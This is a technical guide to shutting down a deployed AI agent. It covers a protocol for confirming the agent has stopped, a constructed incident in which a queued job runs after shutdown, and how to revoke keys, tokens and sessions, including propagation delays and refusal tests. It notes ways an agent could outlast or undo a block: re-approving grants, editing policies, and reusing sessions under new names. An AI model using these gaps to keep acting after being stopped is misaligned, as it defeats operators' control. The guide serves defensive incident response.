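Zhu and Wang's protocol is meant to make that decision systematic by accounting for every carrier of one authority. It begins with a cut, a recorded moment at which the issuer retires the authority. After the cut, nobody can use the old authority to create or extend access. Programs that already have access can still use it, so each vendor must also put up a barrier, after which it refuses all requests under the old authority.

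The protocol permits a vendor to accept a request after the cut but before its own barrier is in place if a record shows that the request came before the barrier and can't lead to anything further. The vendor determines the order from its own log, so clocks at different companies don't need to agree.

Messages in transit must be tracked separately. Suppose the company has just sent its last queued job to a worker, but the job hasn't arrived. The company's queue and the worker's inbox are both empty, yet the job will still run. Zhu and Wang therefore give each handover its own identifier. Every message sent must have a record showing that a known recipient accepted it, a barrier rejected it or it expired. Comparing totals wouldn't be enough, because a lost message and a duplicate could cancel each other out.

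The protocol ends in one of three verdicts:

- Stopped ("quiescent"): every barrier is in place, and the records account for every carrier and message.
- Not stopped: there is evidence of something that can still act, or of a request that a vendor accepted after its barrier. One such finding decides the verdict, even if other information is missing.
- Cannot be determined ("indeterminate"): nobody has found anything active, but some of the evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory.

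A "stopped" verdict applies only to the revoked authority. A worker program that also serves another agent may continue if someone explicitly moves its remaining work to the other agent's authority. The verdict doesn't mean anyone has reversed changes that vendors had already accepted.

Zhu and Wang tested the protocol on only 17 short cases, using local software, and all 17 ended as they had specified in advance. A separate checking program confirmed these results and rejected all 44 records they had deliberately falsified. Only two of the cases involved missing evidence, and one involved a message in transit. The claims about several vendors rest on mathematical proofs, which assume, among other things, that the list of places where the agent can act is complete. Most companies can't assume that, and they depend on vendors for barriers and receipts, so "cannot be determined" will probably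 be a common verdict.

### The queued job in the constructed example

In the constructed example, the inventory shows a job due at 11:30 but leaves out a setting in the queue program. If the program receives no signal from the agent for ten minutes, it runs the agent's waiting jobs immediately, so that a crash doesn't leave work undone. The operator, who doesn't know about this setting, orders the stop at 10:20.

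| Time | Event in the constructed example | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 10:20 | The operator orders the stop and closes the chat. | Not stopped: the run, the sub-agent and the job can all act. |
| 10:21 | The operator ends the agent's program. The sub-agent acknowledges a cancellation. | Not stopped: the job is still in the queue. |
| 10:31 | After ten minutes without a signal, the queue program runs the job. OpenAI accepts three invitations. | Not stopped: the Admin key still works, and the sub-agent may be active. |
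| 10:40 | Responders freeze the queue, delete the Admin key and remove the AWS role's permissions. | Not stopped: the Google key still works, and nobody has checked the sub-agent's process. |

Stopping the agent triggered the change, which came 11 minutes after the order and 59 minutes ahead of schedule. At 10:25 the operator might well have reported success, because the chat was closed, the program was no longer running and the sub-agent had sent an acknowledgement. Under Zhu and Wang's rules, the job in the queue was enough for a verdict of "not stopped".

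Either of two actions could have prevented the invitations. If the security lead had deleted the Admin key at 10:20, the job would still have started at 10:31, but OpenAI would have refused its requests once the deletion took effect. If the operator had followed step 1 and checked for work triggered by the agent's silence before ending the program, someone could have frozen the queue in time.

The three invitations don't rule out a later verdict of "stopped", because OpenAI accepted them before the key was deleted. Responders still have to record them, and for now the last accepted request they know of was at 10:31. They next have to find someone who can revoke the Google key. Once the key is revoked, they will know of nothing that can still act, and the verdict will change to "cannot be determined". To reach "stopped", they also have to confirm that the sub-agent's process has ended, look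 for keys that the agent created and check that the vendors now refuse requests.

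## Disabling credentials, tokens and sessions

At 10:40 in the constructed example, responders deleted an OpenAI Admin key and removed an AWS role's permissions. Each type of credential needs its own operation, and each operation can leave some access in place.

| Credential | What to disable | What that stops | What can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static API key (a fixed secret) | The key, at the vendor | Requests with that key, from any copy | Other keys the agent created; temporary credentials it obtained with the key |
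| OAuth access token | The token and the refresh token behind it | Requests with that token | New access tokens, if the refresh token still works |
| OAuth refresh token | The token, or the whole grant | Requests for new access tokens | At some vendors, existing access tokens |
| Cloud role session | The role's permissions for that session | Requests under that session | Later sessions; sessions of other roles |
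| Browser session | The sessions at the vendor and at the sign-in service | Actions from that browser | Keys and app grants the agent created while signed in |
| App grant | The grant, and users' ability to approve the app again | The app's access under that grant | Separate API keys; access that a user approves later |
| The agent's identity record | The record and whatever issues its tokens | New tokens | Existing tokens; keys that vendors issued directly |

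In most cases, responders should first disable whatever can be used to get new tokens or sessions, then cancel the ones already issued. If they cancel an access token first, the agent's program may use its refresh token to get a new one a second later.

### Static API keys

Static API keys are the simplest case, because deleting a key at the vendor disables every copy of it, though this may take a while. The security company Aikido found that deleted Google API keys kept working for up to 23 minutes.

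Some programs use a long-lived key only to obtain short-lived credentials. Deleting a service account's key doesn't revoke the short-lived credentials that came from it, according to Google Cloud's reference page *Method*. Responders also have to remove the service account's permissions or wait for those credentials to expire.

### OAuth tokens and app grants

OAuth is a standard way to let an application act in someone's account without giving it their password. The vendor's authorization server records the permission as an app grant and issues tokens under it. The application sends an access token with each request, and when that token expires, it uses a refresh token to get a new access token.

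*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (RFC 7009; Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines the standard request for cancelling a token. The application sends the token to the authorization server, usually with its own credentials. The server checks that the token belongs to that application and then invalidates it.

The OAuth 2.0 token revocation standard (RFC 7009) suits an application that is cleaning up after a user uninstalls it. Lodderstedt and colleagues don't present it as a general defence against stolen tokens. In an emergency, responders may have neither the token nor the application's credentials, especially if they have sensibly kept secrets out of the inventory, so they will usually need the vendor's administration settings instead.

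The server replies to a revocation request with code 200 whether it revoked the token or the token was invalid. If a responder leaves off the last character when copying a token, the reply looks just like a successful revocation. A 503 reply is clearer, since the application must then assume that the token still exists.

Servers that follow the standard must support revoking refresh tokens, but revoking access tokens is only a recommendation. Vendors' own documents show how much the results can differ:

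- Resend's *Revoke Token* covers an email service for developers. Revoking a refresh token there ends the whole grant, including every access token. Nobody can revoke an access token individually.
- Espressif's *OAuth token revocation endpoint* covers a platform for connected devices. Revoking a refresh token there cancels only that one token. If someone submits an access token, the server ignores it and still replies with 200.
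- Connect2id, which makes authorization server software, offers both. One setting determines whether the request cancels a single refresh token or also the other tokens for the same user and application.

How soon a revocation takes effect also depends on the design of the access token. Some access tokens are references that the vendor's servers must look up at the authorization server for every request, so cancelling the record works at the next lookup. Others are self-contained, and a server can check them without contacting the authorization server. The server may keep accepting a revoked token of this kind until it expires, unless the vendor has built a separate way to notify its servers of revocations.

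Some services let an administrator revoke many grants at once. Buildkite, which runs software builds and tests, describes one such control in *Revoke OAuth access for your organization*. During a suspected security incident, an organisation's administrator can revoke existing OAuth access and refresh tokens without contacting support. Affected integrations stop working until users authorise them again.

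The name of the control could give a responder too much confidence. The control doesn't affect personal API tokens, browser sessions or OAuth tokens issued without a refresh token, so an AI agent with an employee's personal API token would keep its access. It also doesn't affect Buildkite's "agent tokens", which belong to the programs that run builds and are unrelated to AI agents.

The revocation also doesn't affect authorizations granted after the administrator confirms it. An agent that controls a signed-in browser might approve its application again, so responders should end the browser session first. They should also expect to lose some of their own tools, because the revocation includes the administrator's OAuth connections for Buildkite's command-line program and remote MCP server. The revocation runs in the background, so the confirmation doesn't mean it has finished.

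### Cloud role sessions

AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* explains how to deny all permissions to every session of a role that began before a given time. When an administrator opens the role in the AWS console and chooses "Revoke active sessions", AWS attaches a rule to the role that does this. AWS sets the cutoff about 30 seconds in the future to catch sessions that begin before the rule has taken effect everywhere. An administrator who writes the rule by hand can choose any cutoff.

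If the responders in the constructed example had used this button at 10:40, AWS would have refused the agent's 10:00 session, but the runtime could have assumed the role again at 10:42 and received a working session. To prevent this, they would first have had to stop the runtime from assuming the role. They instead removed the role's permissions, which affected both existing and future sessions.

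Role chaining is harder to handle. If the sub-agent had already used its session to assume a second role, the rule on the first role wouldn't affect the new session. Responders need a list of the roles the first one could assume, and they need to add a rule to each. The time condition also applies only to temporary credentials. If the agent created a permanent AWS key, someone has to find and disable it separately.

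The procedure has limits that are better discovered in a drill than in an incident. The responder needs the PutRolePolicy permission for the role. AWS doesn't let anyone revoke sessions of service-linked roles, and roles created through IAM Identity Center, its central sign-in service for staff, need a different procedure.

### Where the denial has to sit

An agent that manages permissions may be able to undo a block. The AWS rule in the previous example is part of the role's own settings. The blocked session can't remove the rule, because the rule denies that session every action. But the agent could delete the rule if it has another session or key with permission to edit roles.

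The denial therefore has to be somewhere the agent can't change it with any of its credentials. For staff sessions, AWS's *Use a Deny policy to revoke active user permissions* recommends preparing a denial in advance in a service control policy. This is a rule that a company sets above its individual AWS accounts, and it limits even those accounts' administrators. In an emergency, the responder only has to add the identity to block. AWS's *Revoke active IAM role sessions created by permission sets* assumes that the policy already exists and recommends automating every step that doesn't require the console.

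A service control policy doesn't restrict the management account, from which the company administers its other AWS accounts. An agent with access to that account might also be able to edit the policy, so administrative agents shouldn't run there.

The same problem arises outside AWS. An agent that can manage the company's sign-in service may be able to reactivate its own identity record. For each vendor, the inventory's list of effective permissions should show whether the agent can edit the controls that responders plan to use. If it can, responders must use a higher-level control or remove that permission first.

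### Browser sessions

Some agents control a web browser, and South warns that these agents bypass the usual authorization controls on APIs. The vendor recognises such an agent by a session cookie, a small piece of data the browser sends with each request. Closing the browser window may leave the session valid, so responders should end it in the vendor's settings.

They should also end the session at the company's sign-in service. Otherwise the agent may be able to open the vendor's site and get a new session without entering a password.

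Ending the sign-in session can leave an agent with access. AWS, for example, treats a person's session in its access portal separately from the role sessions they started there, so a program can keep using AWS after the browser session ends. If the agent created an API key on a settings page, that key doesn't depend on the browser either.

If the agent used an employee's account, signing out every session also interrupts the employee. This is usually acceptable, but someone should tell them why they can't sign back in.

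### The agent's identity record

Okta sells sign-in services to companies and has a product for managing AI agents. Its "kill switch" is a manual procedure, according to Okta. An administrator has to disable three objects:

1. The AI agent record, which identifies the agent.
2. The linked application.
3. The associated authorization server.

The agent then can't obtain new tokens, but its existing ones remain valid until they expire, so the procedure needs a fourth step in which an administrator revokes them. Before a drill, the company should also check whether other programs use the same authorization server, because disabling it could cut them off too.

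Policy violations and unusual behaviour don't trigger the switch automatically. Okta plans to add automatic triggers, but for now it tells customers who want a near-real-time response to set up monitoring alerts and keep written instructions for responders. The speed of the cut-off therefore depends on how quickly someone sees the alert.

Disabling the record also has no effect on keys that Okta didn't issue, such as the OpenAI Admin key in the constructed example.

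### Asking other services to end access

A company with dozens of vendors may not have time to revoke access in each one's settings. Two schemes are meant to let a sign-in service or security tool notify the vendors of a revocation. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a request to cancel all of one user's tokens. *OpenID Shared Signals Framework Specification 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Cappalli and colleagues, 2025) defines a way for services to exchange notices about security events. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025), usually called CAEP, defines these notices.

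The table compares these with the older OAuth request.

| Scheme | Sender | Recipient | Content | Meaning of a success reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth Token Revocation | The application with the token | The authorization server that issued it | One token | 200: the token no longer works, or was never valid |
| Global Token Revocation | A sign-in service or security tool | The vendor's authorization server | A user's identifier | 204: revocation has begun |
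| Shared Signals with CAEP | A transmitter, such as a sign-in service | A receiver, such as a vendor | A notice that a session has ended or a credential has changed | 202: the notice has arrived |

Global Token Revocation would be the most convenient for responders, because they wouldn't need the tokens. After accepting a request, the vendor must cancel the user's refresh tokens and make the user sign in again before issuing new ones. Cancelling access tokens is optional, because some vendors have no practical way to do it. The vendor may also send a separate notice when it has finished.

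The scheme is designed for users who sign in. If an agent acts through an employee's account, the request would also cancel the tokens of the employee's other applications. An agent with its own account and a stored secret might sign in again within seconds. Few companies can rely on the scheme yet. Parecki's proposal was an individual draft with no formal standing at the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, and it expired in August 2026.

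Shared Signals and CAEP are further along, as the OpenID Foundation has approved both as final specifications, according to Help Net Security's *OpenID Foundation sets new standards for real-time security event sharing*. The transmitter either pushes each notice to the receiver or holds it until the receiver requests it.

A CAEP "session revoked" notice can apply to a single session or to every session that matches a given user and device. The "credential change" notice covers creating, changing, revoking or deleting a credential. Its standard list of credential types includes passwords and certificates but not API keys, although two services can agree to add others.

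A vendor has to act on a notice only if the two sides have agreed that it must. Tulshibagwale and colleagues let each deployment choose whether to treat the notice as information, enforce it without exception, or do something in between. Some transmitters also send nothing about an identity until the receiver asks for notices about it, so a vendor that hasn't asked about an agent won't be told when that agent's session ends.

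In *Push-Based Security Event Token (SET) Delivery Using HTTP*, by Backman, Jones and colleagues, the success reply to a pushed notice confirms only that the notice was delivered. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) treats that acknowledgement as the third of six stages, with enforcement only at the fifth.

Before a company includes these notices in its procedure, it should ask each vendor which ones the vendor's product supports and what the product does with them. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) sets minimum features for compatible products but doesn't require them to support every use it describes.

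### Removing one grant between agents

Agents can also receive authority from other agents, sometimes from more than one. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) sets out which agents should lose authority when someone withdraws a single grant. Under its rule, an agent loses authority only if every valid chain of grants from a trusted starting point to that agent included the withdrawn grant.

To apply the rule, a program lists every agent that a valid chain reaches. It then removes the grant and makes the list again. The agents that have dropped off the list are the ones to cut off:

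T(e) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

Here G is the network of grants, e is the withdrawn grant, reach(G) is the set of agents that valid chains reach, and the backslash means "without".

In a hypothetical case, a company authorises an onboarding agent and a payroll agent. Both let a directory agent update staff records. The directory agent passes this permission on to a mailbox agent at an outside IT firm. The table shows how three simpler rules fail.

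| What the company does | Who should lose authority | Simpler rule | Result of the simpler rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraws the onboarding agent's grant while the payroll agent's grant stands | Nobody | Cut off the recipient and everyone after it | Too much: the directory and mailbox agents both stop |
| Withdraws the onboarding agent's grant when the payroll agent never gave one | Directory and mailbox agents | Cut off only agents inside the company | Too little: the mailbox agent continues |
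| Withdraws both grants at once | Directory and mailbox agents | Work out each withdrawal separately and combine the answers | Too little: both continue |

The last error is easy to make in software that handles revocations one at a time. When the program checks the onboarding agent's grant, the payroll agent's grant still appears to support the directory agent. When it then checks the payroll agent's grant, the onboarding agent's grant appears to do the same. The program has to remove both grants before it makes the new list.

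Liu and colleagues tested the rules on LangGraph workflows, using 25 combinations of workflow and input. In 320 withdrawals where a shared agent had another source of authority, their rule always kept the agent, while a cruder rule that cuts off the recipient and everyone after it always removed the agent. Across 1,960 withdrawals, the cruder rule was correct 35.7% of the time, and a rule limited to one organisation was correct 49.0% of the time.

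VERA's perfect score is unsurprising because its rule also defines the right answer. The other rules' failures are more informative, but the percentages come from controlled workflows and may be quite different in a real company. In a separate test on almost 40,000 sets of grants in randomly generated networks, combining separate answers missed at least one agent about 21% of the time.

Under VERA, one valid source of authority is enough, so a company that requires two agents to approve an action needs a different rule. The calculation should also be done separately for each permission. If the payroll agent had allowed the directory agent only to read staff records, withdrawing the onboarding agent's grant should end the directory agent's right to change them.

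The method also needs a complete record of grants, and each grant must have its own credentials or permissions. In the constructed example, the sub-agent uses the main agent's role session, so AWS can't refuse one agent's requests without refusing the other's.

Preserving an agent is also not always right in an emergency. If the onboarding agent has given the directory agent harmful instructions, the directory agent could carry them out with the authority it has from payroll. Liu and colleagues accept that withdrawing all of an agent's authority suits other situations, such as a compromised key. VERA is more useful for ending one working relationship between agents that the company still trusts.

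### Narrow and broad cuts

Responders also have to choose how much to block at each vendor. The constructed example offers these choices.

| Credential | Narrow cut | Broad cut |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Admin key | Delete this key; the weekly spending report stops | Delete every Admin key; all administrative automation stops |
| AWS role session | Deny the agent's session | Remove the role's permissions; everyone using the role loses access |
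| Google API key | Delete this key; the room-booking tool stops | Disable the API for the whole Google project; every tool that needs it there stops |

Blocking only the agent's access causes less disruption, but it works only if responders know every credential the agent has. When many employees share a role, AWS recommends blocking the particular user by an identifier that AWS attaches to requests, rather than denying everyone or deleting the role. For a role session, this identifier includes the session name. The program that assumes the role normally chooses that name, so an agent could regain access under a different name unless responders also stop it from assuming the role.

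Disabling access broadly can stop keys that nobody has found from working, but it may also stop payroll or the program that exports the audit log. Suspending an entire vendor account could lock out the responders, so they should know beforehand how to get back in.

The best guide to how much to revoke is probably whether the agent could create more credentials. If it could only read reports, deleting its one key should be enough. If it had an Admin key, revoking more broadly is safer until someone has checked what it created. Responders can often choose something in between. In the constructed example, they could delete every Admin key that wasn't in the 09:50 baseline and leave the older keys working unless the agent could read them.

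### Suspension or permanent revocation

Suspension makes it easier to act early. If the alarm is false, the responder can restore the agent in a few minutes, and junior staff are more likely to use a control they can reverse. The identity record and its settings also remain available for the investigation.

Restoring a suspended credential makes the same secret valid again, including any copies of it. If the agent could read the secret, or may have passed it to someone, the company should revoke the credential permanently and issue a replacement. Suspension is better suited to the agent's identity record or a role, which contain no secret.

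A suspension can also end too early. AWS role sessions can last up to 12 hours, and a session will work again if its permissions are restored before it expires. In the constructed example, the agent's session is valid until 11:00. If someone restores the role's permissions at 10:50 to help a colleague, the agent gets ten more minutes of access. The block should stay in place until every old session has expired, including any that responders don't know about.

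The Google key should be permanently revoked because it was in the agent's environment. At 10:52 in the constructed example, the facilities manager finds someone with access to the Google project, who deletes the key. The room-booking tool will stop working until it has a new key.

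## Testing that later requests are refused

At 10:52 in the constructed example, someone deletes the Google key and Google, the issuer, confirms the deletion. But many other servers also check the key, and some may accept it for several more minutes. To find out when it has stopped working, responders have to keep sending harmless requests with it until they can be reasonably confident that every server refuses them.

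### Why the issuer's confirmation isn't enough

A large vendor checks credentials on servers around the world. Changes reach those servers gradually, which helps keep the service fast but leaves some servers with old information for a while. Engineers call this eventual consistency, and it is a common cause of propagation delay.

AWS's *Troubleshoot IAM* warns that changes to users, groups, roles and policies may not be visible everywhere at once. It recommends verifying that a change has propagated before production work depends on it. Google Cloud's *Access change propagation* gives estimates for changes to permissions:

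| Change | Typical time | Possible time |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a policy that allows or denies access | 2 minutes | 7 minutes or longer |
| Adding someone to a group or removing them | Several minutes | Hours or longer |
| The same change in a group inside another group | Several minutes, generally slower than for an ordinary group | Hours or longer |

Removing someone from a group generally takes longer to propagate than adding them. If an agent gets its Google permissions through a group, the responder should block the agent with a deny policy before removing it from the group.

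These estimates don't cover deleting an API key. According to Google Cloud's reference page, a program that deletes a key through Google's API receives an "Operation" object if the request succeeds. The responder can't tell from that object how a distant server will treat the agent's next call. The Google Cloud console displays a message on deletion saying that the key can no longer be used to make API requests.

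### How long deleted Google keys kept working

That message was wrong. *Google API keys keep working after you delete them* (Leon, 2026) describes tests that Aikido published in May. In each of ten trials over two days, the testers created a key, deleted it and then used it to send three to five requests per second until several minutes had passed without a valid response.

| Google credential | Time from deletion to the last accepted request |
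|---|---|
| Ordinary API key | About 8 to 23 minutes, with a median near 16 |
| Newer Gemini API key, which starts with "AQ." | About 1 minute |
| Service account key | About 5 seconds |

The ordinary keys behaved the same way whether they gave access to Gemini (Google's AI models), Maps or BigQuery (a data service), so the delay seems to depend on the type of credential. The figures for the other two types come from a shorter check, and Leon doesn't say how many trials it included.

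The share of requests accepted didn't fall steadily after deletion. At one minute, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and only 5% in another. *The Register*'s account, reproduced in *Google API keys can remain usable for up to 23 minutes*, quotes Aikido as seeing over 90% of requests accepted in some minutes and under 1% in others.

The testers then ran five more trials from cloud machines in three regions, sending requests from all three at once. In the first minute of one trial, 82% of requests succeeded from the eastern United States, 60% from western Europe and 32% from South-East Asia. Over the full period, the median success rate was about 49% for the American and European machines and 22% for the Asian one. Leon, working from outside Google, couldn't explain the difference. A machine in Singapore doesn't necessarily reach a server there, so a company can't assume that testing from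 three regions covers the servers in those regions.

Ten trials are also too few to establish a maximum delay. If the next deletion behaves like the previous ten, it has a 1 in 11 chance of taking longer than all of them. The testers limited their request rate and couldn't rule out that more requests would have revealed a longer delay. Leon recommends treating the deletion of an ordinary Google API key as a 30-minute operation, which is about seven minutes longer than the longest trial.

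Much shorter delays can still matter: Leon cites an earlier report that deleted AWS access keys could create new credentials for about four seconds.

*This Key Will Self-Destruct* (Honea, 2026) proposes an open standard under which every leaked credential would be "dead, or dying" within 60 seconds of discovery. Google's service account keys could meet that target comfortably if someone deleted them promptly, but even the quickest trial with an ordinary key took nearly eight minutes.

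### Google's response

Google first closed Aikido's report as "won't fix". Leon understood Google's position to be that the delay was a known property of the system and not a security problem. The security company Bitdefender, also relying on Aikido's account, reports that Google considered a fix infeasible. Leon disputes this because Google already revokes other credential types much faster.

On 22 May 2026, Aikido added that Google had reopened the report as a P0 bug, a label for the most urgent problems. No public report of a completed fix had appeared by early October, so companies should keep planning for the longer delay. They can repeat the measurement with a harmless test key to see whether the delay still applies to them.

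According to Abbi Labs' *Is the Google API key (AIza...) in your frontend safe?* (2026), new keys from Google AI Studio, a website for developers who use Gemini, have been tied to a service account since 28 May. These keys may lose access faster than ordinary keys when deleted, but the change doesn't help a company deleting an older key.

### How many requests can still succeed

The delay limits how much anyone can do with a deleted key. If a program sends at most r requests per minute, and the vendor stops accepting the key after W minutes, then:

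accepted requests after deletion ≤ r × W

Suppose that, in the constructed example, a script on another server has a copy of the Google key and uses it 10 times a minute. If the key stops working 16 minutes after the deletion, at 11:08, Google will have accepted at most 10 × 16 = 160 of the script's requests in that time. If the key stops working after 23 minutes, at 11:15, the maximum is 230. The real number will probably be lower, because some servers refuse the key before others do.

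The request rate r of an unknown copy of the key is also unknown, so the responder can use the vendor's rate limit instead, if one applies to the key. A limit of five requests per second, the highest rate in Aikido's trials, would allow up to 6,900 requests in 23 minutes.

The formula counts requests, so it can understate the damage. A single request may delete a whole project or create a second key. An estimated 160 harmless map lookups need little follow-up, but one accepted request with an Admin key could require a new search for credentials.

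### Designing the test

A refusal test repeats a safe request under conditions that make the replies easy to interpret. A responder can set it up as follows.

1. Choose a harmless request. It should read a small amount of unimportant data and change nothing. For an OpenAI Admin key with permission to read projects, listing the projects would do. For a Google key that can use Gemini, Abbi Labs suggests asking for the list of available models.
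2. Make sure the request worked before the revocation. If the key never had permission to use Gemini, a refusal from Gemini says nothing about whether the key still works elsewhere. In a drill, the tester can send the request beforehand. In an incident, it is better to revoke the key immediately and look in the logs for a harmless request that succeeded.
3. Prepare a control credential. This is a valid credential of the same type, with the permissions needed for the same request. The tester sends each request twice, once with the old credential and once with the control.
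4. Send requests by every route. These include several regions, every gateway the company runs and a direct connection to the vendor.
5. Continue until refusals have held for a set period. Any accepted request restarts the period for all routes.

Step 4 uses a direct connection because a company's own gateway may block a request before it reaches the vendor. That block would show that the gateway works, but a copy of the key on another server could still be usable.

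The test also needs a copy of the old secret. Responders can usually get an API key from the secret manager, but a temporary token may exist only in the memory of the agent's program. If they kill the program first, they may have no token to test with. In a drill, the tester can keep a copy of the token in a protected place and delete it when the test ends. In an incident, recovering the token isn't worth delaying the revocation, so responders may have to record the result for that credential as "cannot be determined".

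The key shouldn't appear in the test's own logs. Abbi Labs' example puts the key in the request's web address, but addresses often end up in logs, and Bitdefender advises keeping keys out of them. Where the vendor allows it, the tester should send the key in a request header (a field separate from the address) and make sure the script doesn't log that header.

Testers should record each request's time, route, reply and any request identifier from the vendor. They should send the requests from known network addresses, because otherwise any that are accepted could be mistaken for more activity by the agent.

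### Telling a refusal from an outage

A failed request counts as a refusal only if the vendor's API was working and rejected the credential. Comparing the failed request with the control request makes this easier to judge.

| Old credential | Control credential | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Accepted | The old credential still works. |
| Rejected as invalid or unauthorised | Accepted | The server that answered refuses the old credential. |
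| No reply, or a server error | No reply, or a server error | There is probably an outage, so the result doesn't count. |
| No reply, or a server error | Accepted | The cause is unclear, so the tester should try again. |
| Rejected | Rejected | Something else may be blocking both, such as a network rule or a disabled API. |
| Accepted | Rejected | The old credential still works, and the control needs attention. |

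A "too many requests" reply doesn't count as a refusal, because the key may work again after a pause. If this happens often, the test needs to send requests more slowly.

The wording of an error can show that a request was refused for a reason other than revocation. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *Email about "Secure your Gemini API access by Jun 19, 2026" seems wrong*, a user quotes an error about temporary disruption. Google was previewing a rule that Gemini would reject keys with no restrictions on which APIs they could use. A tester who had just deleted such a key might have taken this error as proof that the deletion had worked, even though the key could still have been valid for other Google services.

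A new control credential can also be misleading. In *AWS secrets engine*, a discussion on software maker HashiCorp's forum, a user reports that AWS sometimes rejected new keys because it had no record of them. The reply quotes documentation that recommends waiting 5 to 10 seconds, or more, before using a new key. The company should create its control credentials well before a test and check that they work.

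Error codes differ between vendors, so a drill is a good time to save each vendor's reply to a deleted key. In an emergency, the responder can then compare new replies with the saved ones instead of looking up what each code means.

### How many refusals are enough

One refusal shows only that one server refused the key once. If a vendor still accepts a fraction p of requests, and each request has the same independent chance of success, the probability that n requests all fail is:

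(1 − p)ⁿ

| Share of requests still accepted | Chance that 1 request fails | Chance that 20 all fail | Chance that 100 all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79% | 21% | Almost zero | Almost zero |
| 5% | 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 99% | 82% | 37% |

Aikido measured the first two rates one minute after deletion in two of its trials. If 5% of requests still succeed, 20 requests have about a one in three chance of all being refused even though the key still works.

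Real requests aren't independent. A program may keep reaching the same server, so 100 refusals from one machine can be weaker evidence than the table suggests. Opening a new connection for each request or using several regions may help, but Leon's results show that the company can't choose exactly which servers it reaches.

Sending more requests in the same second can't replace a longer test, because success rates in Aikido's trials rose and fell, and a minute of refusals could come before another accepted request. For an ordinary Google key, a reasonable rule is to test for at least 30 minutes after deletion and to require that no request is accepted on any route in the last ten. Three machines that each send a request every ten seconds would make 180 requests in those ten minutes. If Google still accepted 1% of requests at random, there would be about a 16% chance that all 180 would be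 refused, so a company that needs more certainty should send requests more often or test for longer.

Other vendors need their own waiting periods, because the Google figure could waste half an hour with one vendor and end the test too soon with another. The company can set each period in a drill by deleting several harmless test keys, recording the longest delay before requests are refused, and adding a margin.

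A deleted key may start working again, even after a long run of refusals. Google keeps deleted API keys for 30 days, and Google Cloud's *gcloud services api-keys undelete* describes a command for restoring them during that time. In the constructed example, the facilities manager might restore the old key to get the room-booking tool working, which would also make the agent's copy work again. The responders should tell the manager to wait for a new key, and they should test the deleted one again before closing the incident.

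### Six stages between revocation and prevented changes

A refusal test looks at the vendor from outside. When a company runs its own gateways between agents and tools, it can also check what happens inside. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, by Liu and colleagues, divides the process into six stages:

| Stage | Condition |
|---|---|
| C0: issuer committed | The issuer has recorded the revocation. |
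| C1: queued | The sending system has saved a notice for delivery. |
| C2: transport acknowledged | The receiving system has acknowledged the notice. |
| C3: persisted | The receiving system has verified the notice and stored it. |
| C4: gateway enforced | Every gateway has saved the block and returned a receipt. |
| C5: effect prevented | No forbidden change goes through during a set observation period. |

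C5 needs evidence from the place where the change would appear, such as a database. A gateway's own report that it refused a call isn't enough. Liu and colleagues define completion as:

Complete(e, W) = C0(e) ∧ C4(g, e) ∧ C5(g, e, W), for every gateway g that may accept e

Here e is the withdrawn permission, W is the observation period and ∧ means "and". The formula leaves out C1 to C3 because they show only how far the notice has propagated.

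Those stages can't settle the question. Suppose two companies have identical records up to C3. Every gateway at the first company then blocks the agent, but one gateway at the second never gets the message and carries out a call. A program that reads only the records up to C3 must give the same answer for both companies, so if it correctly reports completion at the first, it will wrongly report completion at the second.

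Their main experiment created this situation on 16 cloud machines. Two receivers each passed revocation notices to four gateways, and the testers blocked one receiver's connection to its gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored every notice. The testers then sent 225 calls, each of which would create a file or database row if a gateway allowed it.

| Condition | Calls carried out in each round |
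|---|---|
| Normal delivery | 0 of 225 |
| One receiver unable to reach its gateways | 112 of 225 |
| Connection restored | 0 of 225 |

The result was the same in all 30 rounds, and in another 30 on a separate set of 16 machines. Delivery can therefore succeed even when some gateways fail to block any calls.

The 112 calls make up 49.78% of the total because, before the experiment began, the testers had assigned exactly that many to the four gateways they planned to isolate. This failure rate therefore wouldn't necessarily hold elsewhere. If the testers had isolated only one gateway, 28 or 29 calls (about 12 to 13%) would have gone through. The experiment also doesn't measure how often such a connection fails in practice.

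A second test used an AI agent that could react to each result. It worked on ten file and database tasks, twice under each condition. The testers revoked its access after its first tool call.

| Result after revocation | All gateways blocked | Revocation stored but not enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one later call | 17 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Later calls | 31, all refused | 344, all allowed |
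| Changes to files or databases | 0 | 145 |

The difference between 145 changes and none is clear, but dividing 344 by 31 wouldn't give a useful measure of risk, because an agent that is refused may stop early, while one that can continue makes more calls. The agent also completed its task in only 4 of the 60 runs in the whole test, and a more capable agent might make different calls.

After a successful block, the 17 agents that tried again made fewer than two calls each on average, and three others made none. A company that waits for the agent's own failed requests may therefore see too few to judge whether every gateway refuses the agent, which is another reason to run a separate test.

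Sending the notice by a second route doesn't automatically repair a missed block. Some systems can collect waiting notices on request, but once a receiver has acknowledged a notice, the sender may treat it as delivered and stop holding it. The receiver or gateway then needs another way to learn of the revocation. Liu and colleagues recommend basing repairs on missing gateway receipts, or keeping the notice pending until all the receipts arrive.

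They also compared three rules for declaring a revocation complete, using eight constructed cases of which only one was complete. Accepting storage at the receiver as proof gave seven false results, and accepting gateway receipts gave five. Their full rule gave none, which is expected because the cases were designed around it. The receipt rule's errors are still useful to know about, since some came from ending the observation too soon or from missing evidence about the tool's data.

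A customer of OpenAI or Google usually can't ask for a receipt from every server, so repeated refusals from several routes are the nearest substitute for C4. Checking the vendor's stored settings can provide evidence for C5. The tester can also use the old credential to attempt a harmless change, such as renaming an empty test project. An error message followed by an unchanged name is better evidence than the error alone, because a vendor can make a change and then fail to report success.

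### The refusal test in the constructed example

In the constructed example, the responders start testing the Google key at 10:53. They use a harmless request that had worked that morning, according to the room-booking tool's log. Every ten seconds, machines in Europe, the United States and Asia each send it once with the deleted key and once with a control key.

| Time | Result in the constructed example | Decision |
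|---|---|---|
| 10:53 | Google refuses the deleted key from Europe but accepts it from the United States. | Continue; the key still works. |
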